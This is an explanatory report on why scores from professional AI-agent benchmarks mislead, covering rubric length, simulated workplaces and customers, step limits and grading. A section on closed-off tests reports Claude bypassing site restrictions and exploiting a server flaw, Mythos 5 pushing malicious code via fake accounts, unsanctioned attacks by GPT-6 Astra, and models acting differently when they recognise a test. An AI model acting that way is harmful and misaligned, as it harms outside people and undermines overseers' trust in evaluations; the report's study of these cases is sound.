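Suppose an agent meets each criterion 90% of the time, independently of the others, and passes a task only if it meets every criterion. On a benchmark with 50 one-criterion finance tasks and 50 ten-criterion legal tasks, the agent would score 90% in finance, about 35% in law (0.9^10) and about 62% overall. A reader would conclude that the agent was much worse at law, even though it was equally likely to meet any given criterion in both fields.

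A pass mark below 100%, like the 95% in DAYJOB, changes the pattern. The last column of this table uses the 70% mark from *$OneMillion-Bench*, with the simplifying assumption that all criteria carry equal weight:

| Criteria in the task | Average share met | Pass if all are met | Pass if at least 70% are met |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 90% | 73% | 73% |
| 5 | 90% | 59% | 92% |
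| 10 | 90% | 35% | 99% |

With the 70% mark, the ten-criterion task becomes the easiest to pass, because the agent can miss three criteria on it but none on the tasks with one or three criteria.

In practice, criteria are rarely independent. One wrong figure early in a valuation can make an agent fail several criteria, while an agent that gets it right may meet them all. The true pass rate on long rubrics is therefore higher than the 35% in the table, but fields whose rubrics differ in length are still hard to compare. Vidgen and colleagues report an average of 2.93 criteria per banking task in the original APEX-Agents, 4.57 per legal task and 4.68 per consulting task. An agent with the same pass rate in banking and law might therefore be meeting a larger share of the legal criteria.

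### What a broad test is good for

Broad benchmarks do have one advantage, which is that training on similar tasks is a harder way to raise the score. Cura 1T's developers did this for MedAgentBench, a narrow test, but doing the same for 55 fields would take far more work. Sun and colleagues make it harder still by publishing only about a tenth of their tasks, and Snorkel AI says new tasks will replace some of the public ones about every six months.

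Covering many professions doesn't fully prevent companies from training for a benchmark. AI companies report GDPval results when they release models, which gives them a reason to train for it. Snorkel AI sells a large set of GDPval-style tasks for both training and evaluation. A company that trained on those might improve on tasks with clear instructions and a finished document, like GDPval's, without improving as much on work that requires talking to colleagues.

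A broad test is also a better guide to general progress. Patwardhan and colleagues found that OpenAI's models improved roughly linearly over time across the 44 occupations, and gains in a single field would not easily explain that trend. Rankings that pool many tests also tend to be more stable than rankings from one test.

Covering many fields can reveal weaknesses that narrower tests miss. Sun and colleagues compared their list of 55 fields with 16 earlier benchmarks and found 13 fields that none of those benchmarks covered. With partial credit, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 both averaged roughly 55–85% in computational mathematics and in agriculture and environment, but less than 25% in education. A school that saw only the mathematics scores might greatly overestimate how well these models would do on education tasks.

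### Checking a combined score

To check a combined score, a reader needs the results by field and by type of task, with the number of tasks in each. They can then leave out the fields they don't need and weight the rest by how much of that work they have. A law firm that mostly reviews contracts would give contract review the most weight, even if the benchmark has more tasks on legal research.

A benchmark's score for a field means little if it is based on only a few tasks. Snorkel AI lists 19 tasks in business and finance for Agents' Last Exam v1.1, 19 in health and medicine, and 2 in law. Passing one more health task raises the health score by about five percentage points. With two legal tasks, the only possible pass rates are 0%, 50% and 100%, and an agent that failed both would lose less than two points overall. One of the sample legal tasks is to calculate fees from a billing register,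 and even a high score on 50 such tasks would be weak evidence that an agent can review contracts.

An incomplete breakdown can also mislead. Snorkel AI's summary table for Grok 4.5 lists scores of 40% for law, 58% for education, 35% for healthcare and 37% for quality-assurance analysis. All four are above the overall score of 29%, so the average for the remaining tasks must be below it. A buyer in another field should ask for that field's own score before relying on the overall score or the four in the table.

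## Simulated workplaces and simulated people

A benchmark with the right mix of tasks can still mislead if the setting is unrealistic. Hospitals don't give untested agents access to live patient records, and banks don't let them move real money, so researchers build substitutes. Li and colleagues give cost, safety and privacy as the main reasons, and note that researchers can't restart a real-world test from the same point. They also found that researchers know how to check whether a substitute works correctly, but have studied much less how closely it resembles the real setting.

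### Copied records and invented companies

The closest substitutes for a real workplace, such as MedAgentBench and PhysicianBench, run real software on real, de-identified data. The agent has to cope with outdated diagnoses, duplicate entries and other clutter that a benchmark builder might not think to invent.

But the copy doesn't change on its own. An agent can order a blood test, but nobody draws the blood, so no result comes back. No nurse adds a note while the agent is reading. MedAgentBench doesn't even save the orders. SREGym is more realistic in this respect because its applications keep running and react to what the agent does, although software generates both the traffic and the faults.

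Mock applications with invented data, like the online shop in τ-bench or the simulated company in EnterpriseOps-Gym, are further from real work, but their builders know what the database should look like at the end of a task, can plant a contradiction for the agent to find, and can restore the same starting point before every run. They can also publish the data without exposing anyone's private details.

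The drawback is that an invented company has only the problems its designers thought to include. Real companies have undocumented exceptions, half-finished work and customer details that are wrong for no particular reason. APEX-Agents probably has more of these problems than most benchmarks, because professionals spent days on each invented assignment, but this makes its environments expensive to build.

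### A language model in place of the software

In many professions, researchers have no software they can copy, so *OccuBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to generate the software's replies. The benchmark, released in April 2026 by Alibaba's Qwen team and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, has 382 tasks based on 100 job scenarios in 65 specialised domains, including emergency triage, expense auditing, customs processing and nuclear safety.

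The simulator is a language model that gets rules for how the environment behaves, a list of the tools the agent can use, the starting state (such as which patients are waiting), and an explanation of what each part of that state means. When the agent calls a tool, the simulator reads all this and the exchange so far, then writes the reply that real software might have given. No database tracks changes to the state. If the agent moves a patient into a room, the only record is the earlier text, and the simulator has to stay consistent with it. The average task takes about 16 tool calls, so the simulator has many chances to make a mistake.

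In one task, a delivery vehicle starts with its battery at 28% and must stay above 15%. Claude Opus 4.6 recharged first, arrived with 82% and passed. DeepSeek V3.2 set off immediately, arrived with 12.5% and failed. This is a reasonable test of planning ahead, and the researchers didn't have to program a vehicle or a map.

But the same trip used 18 percentage points of charge in one run and 15.5 in the other. DeepSeek would have failed either way, but in a closer case the result could have depended on the figure the simulator made up. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their simulators reproduce a field's logic but not its data. They see the benchmark as testing whether an agent checks the right things in the right order, and recommend adding tests on real systems when exact figures matter, as in finance.

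### Faults the agent can and can't see

A simulator can also easily imitate the failures of real software. Hu and colleagues do this by adding a few rules to the simulator's instructions. By default, each task has two faults, each affecting two tool calls in a row. Visible faults are error messages, such as a timeout. Silent faults are replies that look normal but have missing fields, contain only the first item or two of a list, or show old values. In both cases, the agent gets the correct reply if it tries again after the fault has passed.

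| Model | No faults | Visible faults | Silent faults | Both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 79.6% | 75.9% | 70.4% | 67.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.3% | 73.3% | 63.1% | 65.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 68.1% | 53.9% | 63.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 64.1% | 50.0% | 40.6% | 40.1% |
| Average of nine models | 67.5% | 62.6% | 53.4% | 54.4% |

All nine models did worse with silent faults than with visible ones. That makes sense, because an error message is a cue to try again, whereas a short list of patients could be complete. Hu and colleagues also conclude that silent faults are harder than a mixture of both kinds, but the evidence is weak, because the averages are only one point apart and five of the nine models did worse with the mixture.

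OccuBench's faults are also easier to deal with than many real ones. If a clinic never did a test, asking the software again won't produce the result, so the agent has to ask someone, order the test or decide without it. The faults in OccuBench don't require that kind of decision.

### Changing the simulator

Hu and colleagues ran eight agents with three simulators. The agents passed 67.9% of the tasks on average with Gemini 3 Flash, the default simulator, and 63.4% with Qwen 3.5 Plus, but only 29.3% with GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 was the best agent with all three simulators, but its score fell from 79.6% to 42.4% when it also simulated the environment.

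In one published example, an agent in an emergency department had to discharge one patient and move another into the vacated room. GPT-5.2 invented two extra empty rooms, and the agent used one of them and failed the task. In another example, a support task, GPT-5.2 left the only suitable database specialist off the staff list, so the agent couldn't assign the right person.

The third example is less clear. GPT-5.2 rejected a return because it calculated that the 30-day return period had ended, which Hu and colleagues count as an invented rule. But the order details mentioned a 30-day period, so a real shop's software might well have rejected the return too. The task was solvable with Gemini 3 Flash partly because that simulator did not take the date into account.

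Hu and colleagues built the tasks with Gemini 3 Flash as the simulator, ran each one several times, and removed those that agents always or never passed. Some of the remaining tasks may be impossible with another simulator, so the drop to 29.3% probably reflects this mismatch between tasks and simulator as well as GPT-5.2's errors.

The agents' ranking changed much less than their scores. Replacing Gemini 3 Flash with Qwen 3.5 Plus as the simulator left 24 of the 28 pairs of agents in the same order, and replacing it with GPT-5.2 still left 21. OccuBench is therefore better evidence of which of two agents is stronger than of how much professional work either could do. GPT-5.2's healthcare score of 76% with the default simulator is not a reliable estimate of the share of a hospital's own tasks that it would get right.

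### Simulated customers and real ones

A language model can also play the person the agent talks to, as in τ-bench and PatientAgentBench. Researchers can then run thousands of conversations without recruiting anyone, and give the simulated person the same instructions for every agent. Two studies from 2026 tested whether the results hold for real people by replacing τ-bench's simulated customer with human participants.

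In the larger study, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people online to play the customer in all 165 tasks, with three conversations per task. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time. The researchers then had 31 language models play the customer with the same agent and tasks. Most of the general-purpose models produced higher success rates than the human participants did, and the highest, 77.8%, overstated the agent's success by about 14 percentage points.

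The simulated customers were easier to deal with than the human participants. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of the participants', and 49% were polite, compared with 15%. Simulated customers often gave their name, email address and order number straight away, where a person might say only that they needed help with a return. The simulated customers also complained less and were more likely to suggest another approach.

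Asking the model to act more naturally doesn't easily fix this. Zhou and colleagues scored each simulator from 0 to 100 on its overall resemblance to the human participants. When they gave GPT-5-mini a more realistic customer prompt on 50 tasks, some of its habits became more human, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Four models that other researchers had trained to imitate people did produce lower success rates than the human participants, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to trouble following the role-play instructions, not to greater realism.

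The second study, *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), used only 18 shop tasks and an older agent, GPT-4o, but recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The researchers ran the agent five times on each candidate task with a simulated customer, then picked three tasks it never passed, three it passed once, and so on up to three it passed every time. This selection set the simulated success rate at 50%. With the US participants the rate was 45.2%, so the simulation overstated the agent's success, as in the larger study, but by less.

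The bias also depended on the difficulty of the task. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of the US participants on tasks it had never passed with a simulated customer, and with only 39.0% on tasks it had passed three times out of five. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulation understates success on the hardest tasks and overstates it on moderately difficult ones. But some of the improvement on the hardest tasks may be due to chance, as with any tasks chosen because a model failed them.

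The agent's success rate also varied with the user's dialect. Among US participants, it succeeded with 50.6% of attempts by speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% by speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among those aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%. The overall difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. A benchmark can't measure this gap if its simulated customers all write in much the same way.

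Some researchers vary the simulated customer instead. In *AgentWorld*, Agarwal, Das and colleagues (2026) gave simulated users different personalities and saw pass rates of 50% and 100% on the same task. The experiment had only 19 simulations, so this is weak evidence that personality matters.

Neither of the two human studies measured success with real customers, because the participants were following a script. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with human participants and 45 with simulated users, and found that the user was responsible for 62.2% of the failures in the first group and 40.0% in the second. Some participants probably misread or skipped part of their instructions. Real customers have no script to misread, so real success rates could be higher than these studies suggest. But real customers may also be angrier or more confused than paid participants, which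 could lower those rates.

Seshadri and colleagues cite an earlier study, from 2025, in which Lu, Huang and colleagues avoided role-play by comparing simulated shoppers with real online shopping sessions. The simulated shoppers took substantially different steps from the real ones.

Simulated customers don't always follow their own instructions either. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) kept GPT-5.5 as the agent and had seven models play the customer in 375 tasks from the τ-bench family. The agent's average success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%, depending on the model playing the customer. Two published τ-bench scores are therefore hard to compare unless the same model played the customer in both.

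In 24.4% of the successful conversations, the simulated user broke at least one of its instructions. Most often, it gave information before the agent asked. One opened with "I'm John Smith, by the way" and a phone number. This had little effect on how often the agent passed, but the test no longer measured whether the agent would ask the right questions. In another conversation, the user said it was turning off airplane mode but never did, and the agent still passed.

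Jain and Sandhu measured only whether simulated users obeyed their scripts. A simulator could do so perfectly and still behave nothing like a customer.

### Why most tests are closed off

APEX-Agents, HealthAgentBench and many other benchmarks give the agent no web access, because web pages can change between runs, which makes results hard to repeat, and because the agent could find the answers online. Legal Research Bench allows web access despite these drawbacks, because a lawyer has to check whether the law is still current. A benchmark without web access can't test that, or whether the agent can tell a reliable website from an unreliable one.

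Keeping a test off the live internet also protects people outside it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several cases in which Claude took actions it shouldn't have on real websites. It submitted a sensitive form, used a software flaw to run commands on a server, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, but it suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

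A more serious incident happened in July 2026 at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of the 43 runs. AISI (2026) reports that in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No harm resulted.

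AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests afterwards. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes AISI made before resuming them, including tighter control of internet access and live monitoring.

The AISI case involved hacking tasks with the model's cybersecurity safeguards switched off, so it is weak evidence of how an agent would behave while doing a company's accounts. The form that Claude submitted is closer to ordinary office work, because agents in operations fill in forms all the time. A mock application can't show what happens when an agent sends the wrong form to a real government office.

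Researchers can study such behaviour safely in simulation. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), language models simulated the entire setting, including everything outside the intended target. GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models, but none of its actions reached a real system. As in OccuBench, the results depend on how convincing the simulator is.

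### When a model recognises a test

An agent may work out that it is in a test from clues such as a phone number starting with 555 or an oddly tidy database. If it then behaves differently, its score doesn't measure how it would act at work. The score could be wrong in either direction, since the agent might be more careful because it expects someone to check its work, or more reckless because it assumes nothing is at stake.

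In its follow-up to the July incident, AISI replayed the scenario in a simulation. Newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5, but they also said more often that they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's news report *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. If awareness explains it, the newer models might behave worse in real use than in the replay.

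However, Mythos 5 also attacked when it didn't believe that its targets were simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that its reasons for believing that targets were simulated were often invalid. It also often attacked in situations where it said, if asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. In a separate investigation, Anthropic edited the transcript of another security test to make it clearer that the setting was real, and Mythos 5 still took offensive actions. So testers shouldn't excuse bad behaviour just because the model said it was only a test.

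In professional benchmarks, an agent's recognition that it is being tested probably affects its conduct more than its skill. Knowing that it is being graded won't enable an agent to calculate a tax deadline correctly. But whether it asks before deleting a file, or tells a customer about its own mistake, could depend on whether it thinks the file and the customer are real. Results about conduct are more convincing when the testers report how often the agent said it was being tested and whether it behaved differently in those cases.

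### Checking what the environment leaves out

To judge a published result, a reader can list what the real job involves and look for each item in the benchmark's description. These are some of the things most often missing:

| In the real job | What to look for in the benchmark | Likely effect if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Missing records | Facts that the agent can't find anywhere, so it has to ask or decide without them | Score too high |
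| Interruptions | New messages or changed instructions during a task | Score too high |
| Colleagues to ask | Someone who gives useful answers to the agent's questions | Score too high or too low |
| Irreversible actions | Checks for unwanted changes, not just for the right result | Score hides the damage |
| Unclear or impatient customers | A comparison of the simulated customers with real people | Score probably too high |

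In APEX-Accounting, the agent never needs to ask anyone a question, and a wrong entry has no consequences. For a company that wants an agent to close its monthly accounts, a score on this benchmark is fairly good evidence of how the agent would handle a month when all the paperwork is in the folder, but much weaker evidence of how it would handle a month when it has to chase a supplier for a missing invoice.

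The company could then test the missing parts itself. Zhou and colleagues suggest that benchmark builders use simulated users for broad comparisons and have people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking and main conclusions hold. A buyer can do the same with a few past cases and a copy of its own files. It could remove a document the agent needs, have an employee play the supplier, and change the instructions halfway through.

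## Limits on steps, time and tokens

A stuck agent can keep calling tools for hours, so benchmark builders limit each attempt's steps, time, or tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes). MedAgentBench allows eight rounds, APEX-Agents originally allowed 250 steps, and HealthAgentBench allows one to two hours. A score therefore shows how often an agent succeeded within the limit, and the agent might have succeeded more often with a higher one.

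### One point on a curve

As the step limit increases, the share of attempts that succeed within it rises or stays the same, levelling off at the share that would succeed with no limit. A benchmark with a single step limit reports this share only at that limit.

A step limit can change which of two agents scores higher. Suppose agent A works fast and checks little. Without a limit, it would succeed in 50% of attempts, and most of those successes would take no more than 20 steps. Agent B reads everything before it starts. Without a limit, it would succeed in 70% of attempts, but it rarely finishes within 20 steps.

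| Step limit | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% × 0.80 = 40% | 70% × 0.30 = 21% |
| 40 | 50% × 0.96 = 48% | 70% × 0.60 = 42% |
| 60 | 50% × 1.00 = 50% | 70% × 0.90 = 63% |

Agent A scores almost twice as high as agent B when the limit is 20 steps, but agent B leads by 13 points when the limit is 60.

A reader who has only one score can still work out how much the limit could matter. Extra steps make no difference to a run that ended by itself, but a run that hit the limit might have succeeded later. If H(B) is the share of runs that failed by hitting the limit, then:

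F(B) ≤ success rate without a limit ≤ F(B) + H(B)

This assumes that the agent would have acted the same way under a different limit, which may be false if the agent is told the limit.

### Timeouts in APEX-Agents

Vidgen and colleagues report how many runs went past 250 steps in their January results, so the upper bound is easy to calculate. These are six of their eight models:

| Model | Pass@1 | Runs past the limit | Upper bound without a limit | Steps per run | Tool calls per run | Tokens per run |
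|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24.0% | 3.2% | 27.2% | 54 | 55 | 5.3 million |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.0% | 2.7% | 25.7% | 35 | 45 | 1.0 million |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.4% | 0.2% | 18.6% | 19 | 27 | 0.5 million |
| Grok 4 | 15.2% | 0.0% | 15.2% | 31 | 31 | 0.6 million |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.7% | 6.5% | 11.2% | 43 | 26 | 1.6 million |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 4.0% | 29.8% | 33.8% | 92 | 91 | 1.6 million |

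The limit hardly affected the closed models (those available only through the developer's service), with between 0% and 3.2% of their runs timing out. For example, a higher limit could not have raised Claude Opus 4.5 above GPT-5.2.

The open-weight model Kimi K2 Thinking timed out in 29.8% of its runs. Its upper bound would put it first, but it probably wouldn't have come close. If each timed-out run counts as 250 steps, those runs contribute about 75 steps to its average of 92, and the remaining runs averaged only about 25 steps. The model seems to have either finished fairly quickly or repeated steps without making progress, which fits what Vidgen and colleagues saw when they read the records.

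The other models' failed runs also tended to be longer. Vidgen and colleagues compared runs in the 937 cases where an agent had both passed and failed the same task, and found that the passing runs were about six steps shorter on average.

The tighter limit of 100 steps in version 1.1 is more likely to stop an agent that takes 54 steps per run, as Gemini 3 Flash does, than one that takes 19, as Claude Opus 4.5 does.

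### What happens when the limit changes

Three benchmarks from other kinds of work show the effect of changing the limit. CLASHarness has agents sort out contradictory reports from other software agents, EpiBench has them search research papers, and SceneActBench has them build and animate 3D scenes. Their results help explain how limits work but are weak evidence of what a legal or medical agent would score.

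*CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) ran six models on the same 600 tasks with limits of 20, 30 and 40 steps. The reference solutions take about 10 steps on average and never more than 18, so they all fit within even the lowest limit.

| Model | 20 steps | 30 steps | 40 steps | Runs that hit the 20-step limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.2% | 25.7% | 27.0% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.8% | 20.7% | 21.3% | 3.3% |
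| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 20.3% | 26.0% | 27.2% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 18.5% | 23.5% | 25.0% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.8% | 19.0% | 29.2% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 3.0% | 10.0% | 13.0% | 89.2% |

Doubling the limit from 20 to 40 steps added less than 2 points for the two Claude models, 10 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 16.3 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which rose from fifth place to first. Gemini 3.8 Flash was clearly behind the older Gemini 3.7 Flash with 20 steps and 2 points ahead with 40, though that lead could be due to chance. It reached 30.7% with 60 steps, when it rarely hit the limit.

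With a limit of 20 steps, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash both ran out of steps in most runs. With a limit of 40, Gemini 3.8 Flash ran out in 19% of runs, while Gemini 3.5 Flash still ran out in 44%, often because it was rereading the same files. A high share of runs that hit the limit doesn't show whether an agent is slow or stuck, so it helps to also report a score at a second limit.

The main CLASHarness ranking also compares models with different step limits. GPT-6 Astra leads with 28.7%, but it had 40 steps while the other models had 20. Its lead over Claude Opus 5 shrinks from 3.5 points to 1.7 when both have 40 steps. Gemini 3.8 Flash, when also given 40 steps, passed three more tasks than GPT-6 Astra.

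Giving agents more steps eventually stops helping. In *EpiBench*, Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) allowed agents 5, 10 or 15 tool calls per question. Success rates rose between 5 and 10 calls and then barely changed. Dong and colleagues conclude that more calls don't help beyond that point because agents struggle to base answers on the right evidence, match evidence from different sources and reuse what they have already found.

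The effect can also depend on the task. *SceneActBench* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) scored runs at different step counts between 10 and 150. Overall scores rose by 12 to 28 points, depending on the system, and the systems' ranking changed. Scores for working out where a camera had stood rose by 51 points on average, whereas scores for reproducing the motion of doors and drawers changed by between −3 and +6 points. A single limit for a whole benchmark can therefore hold down scores on one kind of task while making little or no difference to another.

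*OfficeTown* (Wei, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 406 tasks from simulated organisations, including financial, legal and clinical ones. GPT-6 Astra needed 16 turns to reach an average of 40% of the rubric's points, Claude Opus 5.5 needed 18, DeepSeek V4 Pro 22 and Kimi K2.5 42. A limit of 20 turns would make the gap between models that need few turns and those that need many look much larger than a limit of 48 would.

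### Cutting runs short, rerunning them and announcing the limit

Researchers produce scores at different limits in three ways, and readers may not be able to tell which one they used from a label such as "score at 20 steps".

The least compute-intensive way to test a step limit is to take finished runs and count a success only if it came by step B. One set of runs then gives the success rate at each value of B up to the length of the runs. *When Stored Evidence Stops Being Usable* (Shao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) does this with agents that answer questions by searching a store of old conversations. With the small model Qwen3-8B, the search system LiCoMemory led to 63.1% correct answers, and a second system, HippoRAG, led to 58.2%. Counting only correct answers that took at most two searches lowered LiCoMemory's score on the same runs to 52.2% and left HippoRAG's at 58.2%.

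This method's weakness is that the agent was working under the longer limit, so nothing made it answer early. Zhao and colleagues partly avoid the problem by grading the scene as it stood at each point, finished or not. Their curves can fall because an agent can spoil a scene that was nearly right.

Rerunning the tasks under a lower limit shows what happens when the software actually stops the agent. If the agent doesn't know about the limit and a stopped run counts as a failure, the results should match those of the cut-off runs, apart from chance. Often, though, an agent that reaches the limit can still answer with what it has. EpiBench gives an agent that runs out of steps one last response to do this, while APEX-Agents counts the run as a failure.

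That last answer can raise the score considerably. In one set of runs by Shao and colleagues, a low step limit allowed Qwen3-8B only two searches, and it answered 61.5% of the questions correctly. They then repeated the runs that had used both searches, with a higher step limit. Total accuracy rose only slightly, to 63.2%, but the share of questions answered correctly within two searches fell to 52.8%, because the model now often kept searching. Cutting off the longer runs at two searches would therefore have underestimated the model's accuracy under the low limit by almost 9 points. For the much larger Qwen3-235B, cutting off longer runs gave almost the same result as setting a low limit.

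Telling an agent its step limit changes its behaviour from the start. An agent told it has 20 steps can draft the memo first and check details afterwards, or skip a check. Lai and colleagues told their agents the limit each time, so their results combine the effect of having more steps with the effect of being told about them. This may be why Claude Opus 5 gained 1.8 points when the limit rose from 20 to 40 steps, even though only 0.5% of its runs had hit the 20-step limit. Ordinary variation between runs could also explain a gain of that size.

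The most relevant result for a buyer comes from the test method that matches the planned use. If the company's software will stop the agent after 50 steps without warning, the agent may perform worse than it did in a test that told it the limit.

### Steps, minutes and dollars

A step is a poor unit of work, because some agents do more in one step than others. In APEX-Agents, an agent can call several tools in one step. Claude Opus 4.5 made 27 calls in 19 steps, while Gemini 3 Flash made 55 calls in 54. Suppose a task requires opening 30 contracts and the limit is 20 steps. An agent that opens them one at a time runs out of steps, but an agent that opens three at a time needs only 10. Under a limit on tool calls, like the one in EpiBench, both agents would use 30 calls. MedAgentBench allows only one request per round, so agents can't combine several in one step.

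The scaffold also affects the step count. Zhao and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 5 in their own scaffold and in Anthropic's Claude Code, with the same step limits. The model scored 39.5 overall in their scaffold and 34.6 in Claude Code, and on one set of tasks the gap was more than 20 points. The two scaffolds divided reading, editing and checking into steps differently, but they also differed in their instructions and in how they managed the conversation, so the step count explains at most part of the gap.

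Limits on time and cost would favour different agents again. These four models all had 20 steps in CLASHarness:

| Model | Passed | Steps per task | Time per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.2% | 11.1 | 4.5 minutes | $4.38 |
| Kimi K3 | 21.8% | 15.4 | 16 minutes | $3.62 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 20.0% | 11.4 | 4.2 minutes | $1.22 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.8% | 13.5 | 10.3 minutes | $0.14 |

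Terra and Luna passed almost the same number of tasks in a similar number of steps. Luna would probably have failed many of the tasks it passed if it had a five-minute limit, and Terra would probably have failed many of its own with a limit of 50 cents per task. Time limits are the hardest of these to reproduce because running time depends on how busy the provider's servers are and how quickly the tools respond.

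Token use usually grows faster than the number of steps, because at each step the scaffold resends the conversation so far for the model to read. If every step adds one page, an agent reads 55 pages in 10 steps (1 + 2 + … + 10) and 210 pages in 20. A token limit therefore penalises long runs much more heavily than a step limit does. In APEX-Agents, Gemini 3 Flash used 5.3 million tokens per run but wrote only about 49,000 of them. Scaffolds reduce token use by summarising older messages. Providers also charge less for text the model has recently read; for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal input price.

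A step limit doesn't cap how long an agent reasons, because the agent can think for pages within a single step. Long reasoning still uses time and tokens, and it doesn't always help. Gemini 3.5 Flash passed 13.5% of the CLASHarness tasks with its reasoning effort set to low, but only 3.0% with it set to high. It hit the 20-step limit in 39% of the low-effort runs and 89% of the high-effort runs. A published score for the model would be hard to interpret without both the step limit and the effort setting.

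### The limits of a real workplace

A generous limit hides how much an agent costs and how long it takes. In the January APEX-Agents results, Gemini 3 Flash used about 22 million tokens for every pass, while GPT-5.2, which scored one point lower, used about 4.5 million. Flash may still have been cheaper if its tokens cost much less, but pass@1 doesn't measure cost. A doctor who needs a referral letter before the patient leaves can't wait an hour for an agent to write it, however good the letter is.

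A tight limit understates an agent's ability and doesn't necessarily save money. Lai and colleagues calculate that Gemini 3.8 Flash cost $4.44 per solved task with a limit of 20 steps, $3.50 with 40 and $3.71 with 60. At 20 steps, most of the money went on runs that ended before the agent had finished. These figures exclude the cost of finding the failures, which could easily be higher than the cost of the runs when a lawyer or an accountant has to check every result.

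Neither kind of limit tests whether an agent notices that it is stuck and asks for help. In APEX-Agents, where agents can't ask questions, an agent scores zero whether it repeats the same search 250 times or stops after ten steps and clearly explains what is missing. To reward the second agent, a benchmark would need tasks where stopping is the right choice, like some of those in DMAIC-Bench. Until an agent has passed such a test, a company could hand a task to an employee once the agent has used, say, twice the usual number of steps.

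### Checking the limit

The most useful figure is the share of runs that hit the limit. If the lower-ranked agent's share is smaller than the gap between the two agents' scores, a higher limit probably wouldn't have reversed their order. If the share is large, the score reflects speed as well as ability, and readers need scores at two or more limits to tell whether the agent was slow or stuck. The benchmark's description should also specify what counts as a step, whether the agent knew the limit, and whether it could still answer after reaching it.

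When a benchmark publishes none of this, its score applies only to the limit it used. A company can test the effect of a limit by running 20 or 30 of its own past tasks twice, once with the time and budget it would allow in practice and once with double those amounts. If the results are about the same, the company's limit isn't reducing the agent's performance.

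## How attempts are graded and how grading goes wrong

An agent that finishes within its limits still has to satisfy the grader, and graders make mistakes in both directions. They can fail good work, and they can pass work that nobody did. Professional benchmarks use four main kinds of grading:

| Method | Work it suits | Example | A mistake it can make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing the reply with an exact answer | Calculations and lookups with one correct result | DABstep | Failing a correct answer in an unexpected format |
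| Checking the final state of a database or server | Refunds, bookings, orders and repairs | τ-bench | Passing an agent that did nothing |
| Giving an LLM judge a rubric | Memos, plans and clinical notes | APEX-Agents | Misreading the answer or missing a skipped step |
| Asking experts which of two documents is better | Reports and presentations whose quality is partly a matter of taste | GDPval | Preferring a polished document that contains an error |

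Many benchmarks, including PhysicianBench, combine these methods.

Exact answers are easy to check, but benchmark builders have to decide how much variation to accept. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that CORE-Bench, which has agents reproduce scientific results, accepted such a narrow range of numbers that it understated Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 17%. A check that is too loose accepts wrong answers. For example, a grader that only searches the reply for the word "refundable" will also pass "not refundable".

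Expert comparison is slow and expensive, but it can catch problems that automatic checks miss. Kirgis and colleagues cite a study by the evaluator METR of code that had passed the tests in SWE-bench, a programming benchmark. The study found that the software's maintainers would have rejected half of it.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

In July 2025 Zhu and colleagues published the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which they based partly on a review of 17 widely used agent benchmarks. It turns their two conditions, task validity and outcome validity, into practical checks and adds a third part on reporting:

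- Task validity, or whether success requires the skill being tested: builders should keep the answer key out of the agent's reach, clear away data from earlier attempts, and investigate odd results, such as agents that fail easy tasks but pass hard ones.
- Outcome validity, or whether a pass means the task was done: a database check should accept every correct final state and also look for unwanted changes. An LLM judge needs evidence that it agrees with people and gives consistent verdicts.
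- Reporting: the published results should tell readers how to interpret the scores, including any flaws the builders couldn't fix.

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had weaknesses in reporting.

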